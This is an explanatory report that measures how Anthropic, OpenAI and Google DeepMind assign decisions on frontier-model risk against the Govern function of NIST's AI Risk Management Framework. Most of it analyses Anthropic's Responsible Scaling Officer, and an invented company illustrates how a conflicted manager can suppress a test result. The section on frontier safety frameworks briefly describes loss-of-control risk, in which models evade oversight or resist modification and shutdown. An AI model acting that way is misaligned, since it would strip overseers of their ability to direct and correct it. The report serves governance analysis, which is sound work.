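# Who decides on AI risk at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, measured against NIST's Govern function

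## Background: NIST's framework and the companies' safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable AI systems in the world, known as frontier models. Before one of these companies trains, uses or sells such a model, someone has to judge whether its risks are acceptable, and each company has published a policy on who makes that judgment. No US federal statute prescribes how a developer should organize the decision, but a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published general advice on how an organization should assign responsibility for AI risk. The advice can be used to assess the companies' arrangements, especially how far the people who develop a model are separate from the people who test it, challenge the case for it and approve it.

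### NIST and the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST is a measurement and standards laboratory within the Department of Commerce. It does not license products or fine companies. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, describes NIST's task in AI as developing voluntary standards, guidelines and risk-management frameworks with stakeholders. In March 2026 slides, NIST (2026) likewise described the American approach to international standards as industry-led, market-driven and voluntary.

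Congress told NIST to write a framework for AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to its *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST issued a formal request for information, held three workshops and took public comments on two drafts. It then released version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF, on 26 January 2023. The framework is intended for organizations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI, from a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool to a laboratory that trains a frontier model.

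The *AI RMF Core* (2023), the working part of NIST's framework, divides AI risk management into four functions, and each function into categories and numbered items.

Govern covers policies, roles, accountability and culture. It runs through the other three functions, and its nineteen items include documented roles and executive responsibility for decisions about risk. Under Map, an organization works out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong, until it knows enough to make an initial decision on whether to design, develop or deploy it. Under Measure, the organization should test the system before deployment and regularly afterwards. NIST says independent review can make testing more effective and reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. Under Manage, the organization uses the results to monitor and respond to risks.

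NIST expects most users to set up Govern first, move on to Map, and then return to all four functions as the system and their knowledge of it change. This order is optional, and organizations may apply all of the categories or only a few. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests actions for each item, and readers may use as many or as few as suit their case. NIST also publishes profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular technology or setting. It released one for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026.

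Because of this flexibility, NIST leaves developers of frontier models to set their own risk tolerance. It advises an organization to determine and document that tolerance (item MAP 1.5), and then to show that a system's residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, does not exceed it (MEASURE 2.6). A company could satisfy both items by setting itself a very generous limit and staying inside it. Govern therefore matters a good deal, because it is where an organization decides who may set the limit and who can dispute it.

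### The revision of the AI RMF

In June 2026, NIST's main page on its framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, carried a notice that the agency was revising version 1.0. By 31 August, NIST had a similar notice on its Playbook page, adding that it would update the Playbook after finishing the framework. No public draft of the revised framework appears to have come out by early December 2026, so this report measures the companies against version 1.0.

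The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework. One of Govern's six categories, GOVERN 3, is headed workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and its first item, GOVERN 3.1, recommends that a diverse team inform decisions about risk. NIST's examples of diversity there include disciplines, experience and expertise as well as demographics, so deleting the item would also remove a reason to involve people from outside a technical specialty. The category's other item, on human oversight of AI systems, would presumably have to be moved. The items on documented roles, executive responsibility and testing mention none of the three subjects, so the Action Plan gives NIST no reason to change them, although the revision could go further than instructed.

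The framework's name may change too. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to Wiley Rein, the order does not change documents that agencies have already issued or which technologies federal law covers, but the law firm sees a risk that federal vocabulary will drift away from the terms in industry standards and corporate governance frameworks. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the websites of several departments. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified the day after the order, still lists the AI RMF under its old name.

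### Frontier safety frameworks

The companies' own policies are narrower in scope. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it finds, reduces and accepts severe risks from its most capable models. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, severe risks include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI sorts these risks into four groups: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

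Policies of this type date from 2023. Developers were training ever larger models and could not predict what each would be able to do, so it was hard to choose one set of safeguards in advance. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, proposed Responsible Scaling Policies, in which a developer states beforehand which capabilities would make its current protections inadequate and commits to hold back until they are adequate. Anthropic adopted one in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Governments were also pressing for such policies. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies, including these three, promised to publish frameworks for severe risks.

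Some of what the companies first promised is now required by law. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which covers its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

Three decisions recur in these policies, and OpenAI's text illustrates how much judgment each involves. One is whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the danger rises. OpenAI's highest tier for cyber offense, for instance, includes a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. OpenAI's automated tests are only proxies for such an ability. Some can help rule it out, but none can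 establish by itself that a model has it. OpenAI therefore also considers evidence from expert testers and outside evaluations to reach what it calls a "holistic judgment". In some cases where it could not rule a threshold out, it has treated the model as having crossed it.

The company then judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI weighs the scale and probability of harm against the protections in place, allows a safety margin, and does not deploy a model whose residual risk is above the acceptable level unless further measures reduce it. The remaining decision is whether the company may continue developing the model, use it internally, or release it. OpenAI's framework covers internal deployment in some cases because a model that can evade oversight is dangerous even before release. OpenAI also documents why it considers the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under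 which that reasoning would fail.

Somebody has to interpret the evidence at every point, because a test score never settles the matter. The company produces most of that evidence and has a commercial interest in the answer.

### What "meeting" the AI RMF means

OpenAI writes that its approach to frontier risk is "informed by" emerging standards, including the AI RMF and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. This acknowledges an influence but does not commit the company to any particular item in those standards. OpenAI also has a legal incentive to say this, because California's act requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. A developer can describe how it uses a standard without fully following it.

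No company has to follow the AI RMF, which the OECD classes as non-binding in its policy database entry *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). A company meets an item if its arrangements match NIST's advice. A gap is a departure from that advice, not a breach of law, and the company may have a good reason for it, since NIST lets users choose which items to apply.

Weak governance can still have legal consequences. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors evaluating compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the memo creates no new obligations and requires no particular compliance structure. But companies should be ready to explain how they track risks and how management learns of incidents and responds to them. When deciding whether to bring charges,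 prosecutors will consider how far a company's leaders appear to understand the risks and address them with suitable controls. A developer could therefore ignore NIST without breaking a rule, but if an unlawful act later occurs, a muddled chain of responsibility could count against it.

### Advising, deciding, overseeing and auditing

The companies' policies involve four kinds of actor. Executives run the business. Advisory groups, usually made up of senior staff, review the evidence on a model. The board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. The fourth kind consists of other bodies outside management, such as a trust, an auditor, a testing organization or a regulator. Titles are a poor guide to these actors' powers, so it is more useful to ask whether each advises, decides, oversees or audits.

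Larkfield, an invented company, has just trained a new model. Its policy requires extra safeguards before release for any model that could automate attacks on well-defended computer networks. In two weeks of testing, the model breaks into four of ten practice networks, and the testers cannot rule out that it would do better with better tools. They report that it may have crossed the policy's threshold. Meanwhile, the engineers have built a filter that stops 97% of hacking requests in trials.

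An advisory group of six senior staff reads both reports. Four members recommend a release limited to vetted customers, and two would rather wait for a stronger filter. Larkfield's chief executive may follow either recommendation or neither.

She decides to approve the limited release and accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf: the 3% of requests that get past the filter, and the chance that the testers underestimated the model. If the release goes wrong, she has to answer for it.

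The board's safety committee oversees the chief executive's decisions but does not design filters or rerun tests. It asks her why she overrode two of her six advisers, and if her reasons do not satisfy it, the full board can order a delay or, in the extreme case, replace her. The committee needs the papers before the launch to prevent any harm, because a week later it can only ask for the model to be withdrawn.

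Some months later, an outside auditor reviews the file to see whether people followed the written procedure. The auditor checks whether the testers ran the tests the policy called for, whether the advisory group had seen the results when it voted, and whether the chief executive recorded her reasons. The auditor may well find every step in order, but takes no position on whether the release was wise. Other outside bodies have different roles. A testing organization that examines the model before launch is in effect another adviser, a trust that appoints directors oversees the company indirectly, and a regulator with the power to block a release would be a decider.

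In NIST's terms, the testers' work falls under Measure, the response to their findings under Manage, and the rules on who may do each under Govern. Those rules can look complete on paper and still fail. If the head of the team that trained Larkfield's model also chaired the advisory group, every role in the policy would be filled and every step would take place, but the person leading the review would be the one with the most to gain from the model's release. NIST addresses this problem, at least for testing, in MEASURE 1.3, which calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system.

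## What NIST asks of accountability, challenge and separation

Seven items in the AI RMF bear on who may approve a powerful model: five from Govern, one from Measure and one from Manage. NIST words most of them broadly, and the more demanding ideas, such as separate management for developers and testers, come from its optional Playbook.

### The core text

Under GOVERN 2.1, an organization should document its roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for AI risk, and make them "clear to individuals and teams throughout the organization". NIST does not specify who should hold which role, or require that any two roles be held by different people. A company could meet this item by documenting that one person trains, tests and approves a model, as long as everyone knew.

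Under GOVERN 2.3, which is more specific, executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks associated with AI system development and deployment". The decision itself appears in MANAGE 1.1, where an organization determines whether a system achieves its purposes and whether its "development or deployment should proceed". These are separate questions, because a model can do what its designers wanted and still be too dangerous to release. NIST does not say in MANAGE 1.1 who makes the decision, but the two items together suggest that executives do.

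On testing, MEASURE 1.3 allows "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers" in place of independent assessors, so a company can meet the item without any outsider. These experts must take part in the assessment, but they do not have to lead it or sign its conclusions. The company consults users, outside experts and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so it decides how much outside advice it needs.

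NIST comes closest to a general rule on separation in the caption to a diagram of the AI lifecycle in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The caption describes it as best practice to separate the people who build and use models from the people who verify and validate them. Validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of its intended use, a definition NIST takes from an international standard. An organization working through the framework's numbered items could miss the caption because it isn't one of them.

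GOVERN 4.1 covers policies and practices that foster "a critical thinking and safety-first mindset", but NIST does not specify a mechanism for doing so. Under GOVERN 1.5, an organization plans periodic reviews of its risk management process and the results, and defines who is responsible. The organization also decides how often to hold the reviews, and NIST does not suggest an interval.

GOVERN 3.2 covers "human-AI configurations and oversight of AI systems". NIST uses "human-AI configurations" for arrangements in which an AI system works as a member of a mostly human team. The item is mainly meant to distinguish the people who oversee a system from the people who use it, not to keep developers and reviewers apart. It would matter to a developer that lets one model run safety tests on another, because some person should answer for the results. It gives little guidance on who should approve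 a release, and it sits under the diversity heading that NIST may remove in its revision.

### What the Playbook adds

The Playbook's page on NIST's *Govern* function goes much further. Under GOVERN 2.1, NIST suggests that organizations put development and testing under separate management, so that testers can correct a system's course independently. It also suggests policies to identify, disclose and prevent conflicts of interest, and to counteract confirmation bias and "market incentives that may hinder AI risk management efforts".

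NIST says that in some organizations, testers report through a risk management function or directly to executives. It says this can counter groupthink and the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of what has already been spent on it, and makes the testers' work harder to bypass. The suggestion is about management, so two teams under the same boss would not satisfy it.

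Other entries fill in the rest of the structure:

- Under GOVERN 2.2, which is mainly about training, NIST suggests paths for escalating concerns along internal and external chains of accountability.
- Under GOVERN 2.3, it suggests that management declare its risk tolerances and that organizations consider board committees for AI risk. It notes that some organizations give a designated officer authority, staff and a budget.
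- Under GOVERN 4.1, it recommends involving legal, compliance and risk staff from the start of design. It also recommends whistleblower protections and "effective challenge" of important decisions.
- Under GOVERN 1.4, and not under 1.5 where one might look for it, it suggests naming the people who judge whether the risk management process works and who correct it if it does not.

Both texts are voluntary, but they carry different weight. The core describes outcomes that NIST associates with sound risk management, and the Playbook suggests ways to reach them. A company whose executives took no responsibility for risk would be missing an outcome. If it placed its testers under the head of development, it would be declining a suggestion. It might keep their work independent in another way, and it would be fair to ask how.

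### Separate testers and an executive decision

NIST advises separating model development from testing, but it does not advise separating risk decisions from running the business. GOVERN 2.3 gives risk decisions to executives, who also answer for revenue, hiring and the release schedule. A chief executive who personally approves a frontier model, even over her safety staff's objections, is therefore acting consistently with the guidance.

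It makes sense for executives to own the decision because they can delay a launch, pay for stronger safeguards or cancel a project, while a safety team usually cannot. If the safety team owned the decision, executives could also treat risk as the safety team's problem. In 2011, US bank regulators similarly made business units responsible for the risks of the models they used and left ultimate responsibility with the board.

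The chief executive may have the strongest commercial interest of anyone in the company. Even with separate reporting lines, the heads of development and testing both ultimately report to her. NIST partly addresses these problems with the board committee and the policies against market incentives, both of which are Playbook suggestions. The framework does put one limit on the executive's choice. If a system presents unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones, NIST advises the organization to stop work on it and withdraw it safely until it can control those risks. But the company's own leaders would normally judge whether the risks are unacceptable.

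So the value of independent testing depends on whether the findings reach the executive before she decides, without passing through people who would prefer a different result, and whether they can change her mind. An organization chart can show the route that findings take, but very little about their effect. NIST likewise acknowledges that using its framework will not by itself create the accountability, culture or incentives that risk management needs, and that much depends on commitment at senior levels.

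### Effective challenge and its origin in banking

The Playbook calls criticism that can change a decision "effective challenge", a term from bank regulation. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the quantitative models that banks use to approve loans, value assets and estimate losses. The Federal Reserve called it SR 11-7, and NIST lists it among the references for several Govern items. The regulators were concerned that a model could contain errors, or that a bank could use a sound model for the wrong purpose.

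The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines effective challenge as critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and "produce appropriate changes". Such challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

Reviewers have stronger incentives to look for faults when they work apart from the developers and when pay and company culture reward criticism. The regulators suggested tying pay to the quality of the review. They also warned against relying on a model's users as critics, since users seldom question a result that benefits them. A sales team waiting for a new AI model would have a similar reason not to question it.

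Competence means having enough technical knowledge to conduct the analysis. This can conflict with independence, because the people who understand a new model best are often those who built it. The regulators accepted that developers might do some of the checking most effectively, provided that an independent party critically reviewed the work and did further checks.

Influence is the power to get problems fixed. It comes from explicit authority, standing within the organization and support from senior management. Under the 2011 guidance, reviewers could escalate their findings, and risk-control staff had authority to restrict a model's use. If a review found significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to forbid the model's use or allow it only under very tight constraints until the deficiencies were resolved.

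The regulators wrote that separate reporting lines can support independence, but "it should be judged by actions and outcomes". Reviewers may demonstrate influence through "a pattern of actual instances" in which a bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of a review, so a committee with an impressive charter but no such history has not demonstrated much influence.

NIST's Playbook defines effective challenge more briefly, as a "culture-based practice" in which experts with "authority and stature" question important decisions. The definition includes competence and influence but not incentives, which the suggestions on conflicts of interest and market pressure under GOVERN 2.1 partly address.

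It is less clear whether a challenger needs a veto. NIST refers to experts with the authority to make changes, and the bank regulators wanted control staff to be able to restrict models, which is more than most advisory groups can do. But the regulators also said that influence combines authority, stature and support from above, and they made senior management responsible for ensuring that challenge was effective. The more plausible reading is that an adviser without a veto can still provide effective challenge, but only if there is evidence that executives act on the advice. This arrangement is fragile, because a new chief executive could stop acting on the advice without changing the policy.

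#### Whether the bank guidance still stands

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 letter, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the OCC's copy of the 2011 guidance and a handbook for examiners that NIST also cites in the Playbook.

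The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still treats effective challenge as part of sound practice. It asks for people with expertise, sufficient independence, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The 2011 text discussed independence mainly as a source of good incentives, while the new one makes it a condition in its own right. But the agencies also write that the quality of a review depends on its rigor and effectiveness "rather than on organizational structure", which is a reason not to give a company credit for its reporting lines alone.

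The replacement is a weaker supervisory tool. The agencies say that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own, because both are new and changing quickly. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use such systems. A later OCC framework (2026), written for examiners who assess banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", has a section on internal audit and independent challenge. All of these documents concern banks, and neither the old guidance nor the new applied to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind as developers. Effective challenge therefore applies to them only by analogy and through NIST's voluntary advice.

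The analogy is weaker for AI developers because they have no record of catastrophes to check their predictions against, and could not responsibly wait for one. A bank can compare a year of predicted losses with actual losses, which gives its reviewers firm evidence for a challenge. For cases in which a bank lacked the data for such a comparison, the 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC advised paying even more attention to the model's limitations and keeping senior management fully informed of them. That data is normally missing for frontier models, so it matters more that the testers' doubts reach the executive along with their scores.

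### The three lines of defense

Organizations can divide challenge among three groups, known as the three lines of defense. The first line runs the activity and owns its risks. The second oversees those risks, sets limits and checks the first line's work. The third, internal audit, examines whether the other two do their jobs. In its Playbook, NIST describes the approach as making separate teams accountable for different aspects of a system's lifecycle, such as development, risk management and auditing.

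The 2011 bank guidance shows how the work divides in practice, although it does not use the phrase. The business unit that owned a model had to make sure it was validated and approved. Risk-control staff measured the risk, managed the independent review and could limit the model's use. Internal auditors checked whether the validation had happened on time, whether the validators were objective and competent, and whether staff had followed the policy, but they did not repeat the validation. An auditor who had helped validate a model was not supposed to assess the overall system as well.

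At an AI developer, the training and product teams would form the first line. A group that evaluates models for dangerous capabilities could belong to the second, but only if it reported to someone outside the first. The third would be auditors who do not test models themselves and who could tell the board if the testers had too little time or executives had skipped a step. A later section discusses whether AI developers should have such auditors.

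NIST acknowledges that a traditional three-lines approach "may be impractical for smaller organizations", whose leaders can build a strong risk culture by other means, such as effective challenge. It does not define "smaller", but the exemption presumably exists because a company of thirty people cannot staff three separate teams. A company that can afford to train frontier models would struggle to make that argument. NIST also wants the most thorough risk management for the highest risks, so a small developer of a very dangerous model would have a weak case for lighter treatment. Even an exempt company would need people who could question its decisions effectively.

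### The eight tests

NIST says the actions in its framework are not a checklist. Using them as tests is therefore stricter than NIST intended, but it makes three quite different companies comparable. The table gives the basis of each test, the evidence that would support a pass, and the sign that a company passes only on paper.

| Test | Basis in NIST's text | Evidence of a pass | Sign of a pass on paper only |
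|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Documented roles and authority | GOVERN 2.1 (core) | A policy identifies who recommends, who decides and who can halt a model | Titles come without stated powers, or two policies name different deciders |
| 2. An executive who owns risk decisions | GOVERN 2.3 and MANAGE 1.1 (core) | A named executive approves each decision to proceed and records the reasons | "The company" decides, or the executive signs after the launch |
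| 3. Board oversight | GOVERN 2.3 (Playbook) | Directors see the evidence before release and can order a delay | Directors hear afterwards, or see only management's summary |
| 4. Testing managed separately from development | MEASURE 1.3 (core), the best-practice note, GOVERN 2.1 (Playbook) | Testers report to someone outside development and issue their own findings | Testers have their own team, but the head of development controls their report |
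| 5. Effective challenge | GOVERN 4.1 (Playbook) | Reviewers' objections have changed, delayed or stopped real decisions | Reviewers meet regularly and nothing ever changes |
| 6. Conflicts of interest countered | GOVERN 2.1 (Playbook) | Reviewers with a stake step aside, and their pay does not depend on a launch | A general code of conduct omits commercial pressure to release |
| 7. Protected reporting channels | GOVERN 4.1 (Playbook) | Staff can go around their managers, and the company forbids retaliation | The channel leads back to the person whose conduct is at issue |
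| 8. Periodic review of the process | GOVERN 1.5 (core) | A named person or body reviews the process at set intervals and corrects it | The policy gets a new version number, but nobody checks how the old one worked |

Some of the tests have stronger support than others. Documented roles, an accountable executive and periodic review come directly from the core. For separate testing, MEASURE 1.3 involves people who did not build the system, and the lifecycle note describes separation as best practice, but only the Playbook mentions separate management. Board oversight, effective challenge, controls on conflicts and protected reporting are based on Playbook suggestions. A company that fails one of these four has not followed optional advice, but that advice covers the points where a well-documented process is most likely to fail.

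Some of the evidence is also hard to get from outside, because a dispute between a safety adviser and a chief executive usually stays inside the company unless somebody leaves, sues or talks to a journalist. If there is no public case of reviewers changing a decision, they may never have objected, or the company may have quietly followed their advice every time, so "unclear" is a fairer verdict than "fail". Similarly, one public case of an executive overruling her advisers does not prove that challenge is ineffective, since NIST leaves the decision with her. Repeated overruling without recorded reasons would be much stronger evidence.

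Effective challenge and conflicts of interest need separate tests because a company can manage one without the other. Reviewers with no financial stake in a launch might lack the expertise to spot a flawed evaluation, while engineers with large shareholdings might spot the flaw but keep quiet to protect their investment.

### When the head of training signs off the evaluations

Larkfield, the invented company whose model broke into four of ten practice networks, shows how the tests work together. Suppose its head of training also approves the evaluations, the five testers report to him, and part of his bonus depends on releasing the model by the end of the quarter.

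After the first trial, one of the testers gives the model better software tools and runs the trial again. This time the model breaks into seven networks. The head of training decides that the second run does not count, because ordinary customers will not have those tools. He signs a report that contains only the first result and concludes that the model has not reached the policy's threshold for extra safeguards. The six members of the advisory group read the report and recommend a general release. The board's safety committee receives the same report before the launch and raises no objection. The chief executive approves the release and records her reasons.

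Larkfield would look well run to anyone reading its files. Its policy specifies who signs the evaluations, an executive owns the decision, and the directors saw the papers in time. The company also meets the wording of MEASURE 1.3, since the five testers helped assess the model and did not build it.

The arrangement does not keep testing separate from development, because the head of development controls what the testers report. His bonus is also an uncontrolled conflict of interest. There was no effective challenge either, because the advisers, who may be able, independent and influential, could question the conclusion but did not know about the evidence that would have given them a reason to. Whether the missing result comes out depends on the reporting channel. If the tester can take it to the safety committee without her manager's permission, the directors may still delay the launch.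 If complaints go through the head of training, the directors probably will not hear of it.

He may have been right about the second trial. Perhaps the better tools took an expert months to build, and no likely attacker could reproduce them. He knows the model well, and a process that excluded him would lose useful information. The bank regulators likewise considered developers an important source of information, but not an objective or sufficient one. His argument belonged in the advisory group's papers alongside the result he wanted to discount.

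Larkfield could fix this fairly easily. It could move the five testers under its chief risk officer, have the lead tester sign a report with both results, and let the head of training attach a reply. It could also stop linking his bonus to the release date. The chief executive might read all of this and approve the general release anyway, as GOVERN 2.3 allows. But she would then have to explain in writing why she approved it despite the result on seven networks out of ten, and the safety committee could ask her about it before the launch.

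## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), co-founder Jared Kaplan, both approve the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. Kaplan has been RSO since October 2024. Their authority comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, which is voluntary. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

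### The officer's duties

The RSO is the member of staff responsible for implementing the RSP. Anthropic lists six duties and leaves room for others:

1. proposing changes to the policy when needed
2. approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
3. reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
4. overseeing the policy's implementation, including whether it has enough resources
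5. receiving and addressing reports that the company may not have complied
6. making judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies

The Responsible Scaling Officer combines jobs that the three lines of defense would divide. He helps decide whether a model goes ahead, interprets the rules for that decision, and receives complaints that the company broke them. An employee who thinks Anthropic released a model in breach of the RSP could therefore be complaining to the person who approved the release under his own interpretation of the rules. Staff can also complain to other people, which reduces the problem.

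### How a Risk Report gets approved

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses its models together, including some that only its own staff use. Each report sets out the evidence on what the models can do, the safeguards, the residual risk and the reasons for thinking the benefits justify that risk.

Anthropic's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a report. The company then asks other staff to criticize the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and usually consults trusted outsiders as well. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report with this criticism and make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. After approving the report, they promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with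 their decisions and the internal feedback. The board and the trust have to give their own approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

The written criticism is a strength of Anthropic's procedure. At Larkfield, the advisers and directors never learned of the second trial because the head of training left it out of his report. Under Anthropic's procedure, the tester could include the missing result in her comments, which would go to the CEO and RSO before they decided and to the directors afterwards. Her comments would still have to reach them intact, and Anthropic does not say who collects the feedback or whether anyone may summarize it.

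There is some evidence that Anthropic listens to such criticism. In 2025, before the RSP required Risk Reports, Anthropic wrote a trial version and gave the full text to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to METR, the testing nonprofit. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) includes edits the company made in response to their reviews. This is modest evidence of influence, because revising a report is easier than delaying a model.

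In one section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), Claude, the company's own model family, reviews part of the risk assessment. Claude can't count as an independent critic of a report on Claude models, though an AI reviewer may well find errors that people miss.

### What the policy leaves open

It is unclear whether the RSO could block a release alone. The most natural reading is that the CEO and the RSO must both approve a Risk Report, so either could refuse. The RSP has no wording that lets one of them approve a report without the other, though it does let one act alone elsewhere. For example, a report counts as significantly redacted if the RSO, the CEO, the board or the trust judges it to be, which triggers an outside review for the most capable models.

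But the power to veto Risk Reports may not cover every model, because Anthropic does not write one for every release. If it published a report in February and had a much more capable model ready in April, it would have to publish an analysis of the new model's risks. The RSP does not explicitly require the same approval for this shorter document, so the RSO would have to rely on his duty to approve "relevant" deployment decisions. Anthropic does not define "relevant" or say what happens if he refuses.

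Internal use raises a similar problem. When Anthropic determines that a model used only by its staff poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has analyzed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to start using the model. The August report has a section on a review before internal deployment, so Anthropic's practice appears to go further than the RSP requires.

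The RSP has no tie-breaking rule for a disagreement between the CEO and the RSO, and neither has to take the dispute to the board. Their duty to inform the board and the trust begins when they approve a report, so a deadlock would not trigger it. The trust might still hear of the problem in its regular briefings. If it did not, and the RSO did not go to the directors himself, the CEO would probably get his way, since he runs the company.

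The RSP also does not say who appoints the RSO, how long the appointment lasts or who can end it. Abolishing the post would mean changing the policy, which requires the board's approval after consultation with the trust, but the RSP requires neither step to replace the RSO. A chief executive might therefore find it easier to replace a stubborn RSO than to change the policy.

Anthropic also does not say publicly whether the RSO reports to the CEO or to the board. It promises staff that they can take complaints to at least one executive "who does not report to the RSO", which suggests that the post is senior enough to have other executives under it. Anthropic's employees may know the answers to all of these questions, and GOVERN 2.1 is mainly concerned with clarity inside an organization, but outsiders cannot tell how secure the officer would be after saying no.

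### How the role changed between versions 2.2 and 3.0

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, traces the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to the first RSP in 2023, which also contained the original commitment to pause. In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic expanded the officer's duties and introduced separate reports on capabilities and safeguards.

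Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer made two main decisions: whether a model had come too close to a capability threshold and, if it had, whether the company had implemented the safeguards required for that threshold. Both decisions called for judgment, within limits set by a published standard.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed much of that limit. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The CEO and the RSO now judge the overall risk and whether the benefits justify it. In its announcement of version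 3.0 (2026), Anthropic presented the new measures as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

The RSO's written duties changed less than the decision-making did. In version 2.2, the RSO was responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, mainly by making sure the policy was designed and implemented well. The current description covers only implementation. The RSO also had a personal duty to notify the board promptly of noncompliance that posed a material risk, but the company as a whole now has that duty.

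The change in timing may matter more. Under version 2.2, if the CEO and the RSO decided to go ahead with a deployment, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the trust first. Now they share them promptly after approving a Risk Report. This gives the CEO and the RSO more discretion, because the directors are no longer guaranteed a chance to object in advance. The RSO's independence therefore matters more than it did under the old policy.

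### Who has held the post

The first RSO was Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who was chief technology officer when he handed the role to Kaplan in October 2024. Kaplan is also Anthropic's chief science officer and an associate professor of physics and astronomy at Johns Hopkins University, according to NeuronFeed's short online profile *Jared Kaplan*. Both RSOs have been founders with senior technical jobs at the company whose models they had to approve.

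Kaplan has worked on making models more capable and on making them safer. At OpenAI, which he joined in 2019, he helped write a 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, training data and computing power. That finding is a large part of why companies train ever larger models. At Anthropic he helped develop Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles.

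#### Does this fit NIST's separation of testing from development?

Anthropic could satisfy MEASURE 1.3, which calls for assessors who did not build the model, even though Kaplan is also chief science officer, because subject-matter experts write the assessment and he approves it. The Playbook's suggestion of separate management is harder to satisfy, because it depends on who manages the testers. Anthropic does not follow it if the teams that train models and the teams that test them both report to Kaplan as chief science officer. If the testers report to someone else, his two roles overlap only when he approves the assessment. The RSP requires only that the experts be internal, so it does not settle whether they helped build the model or who manages them.

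There is a good case for giving the job to a research leader. Few people outside research could recognize when a test underestimates a model, as an RSO must. The RSO also needs enough standing to refuse a colleague's request or claim staff and computing power for safety work. The 2011 bank guidance calls these qualities competence and influence, and a co-founder has plenty of both. A compliance officer hired from outside might be more detached but easier to ignore.

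Kaplan would also be unusually hard to push aside, because he will have a position outside his job that most risk officers lack. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned stock market listing, describes a separate company that will hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, which do not include the election of the directors chosen by the trust. That company's initial members will be Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Kaplan.

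The same facts create the conflict of interest. As a founder, Kaplan presumably owns a good deal of stock, which successful models make more valuable. His scientific reputation is tied to the company's research, and he may have to oppose the plans of the chief executive, a fellow founder. None of this shows that he has approved anything he should have refused. But the bank regulators wanted reviewers with an incentive to find faults, and his incentives are mixed at best.

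Automated AI research shows why choosing a Responsible Scaling Officer is difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the RSP's threshold for this ability, but acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A chief science officer should be better than almost anyone at judging whether a model can replace researchers, but he also leads the kind of work that such a model would speed up.

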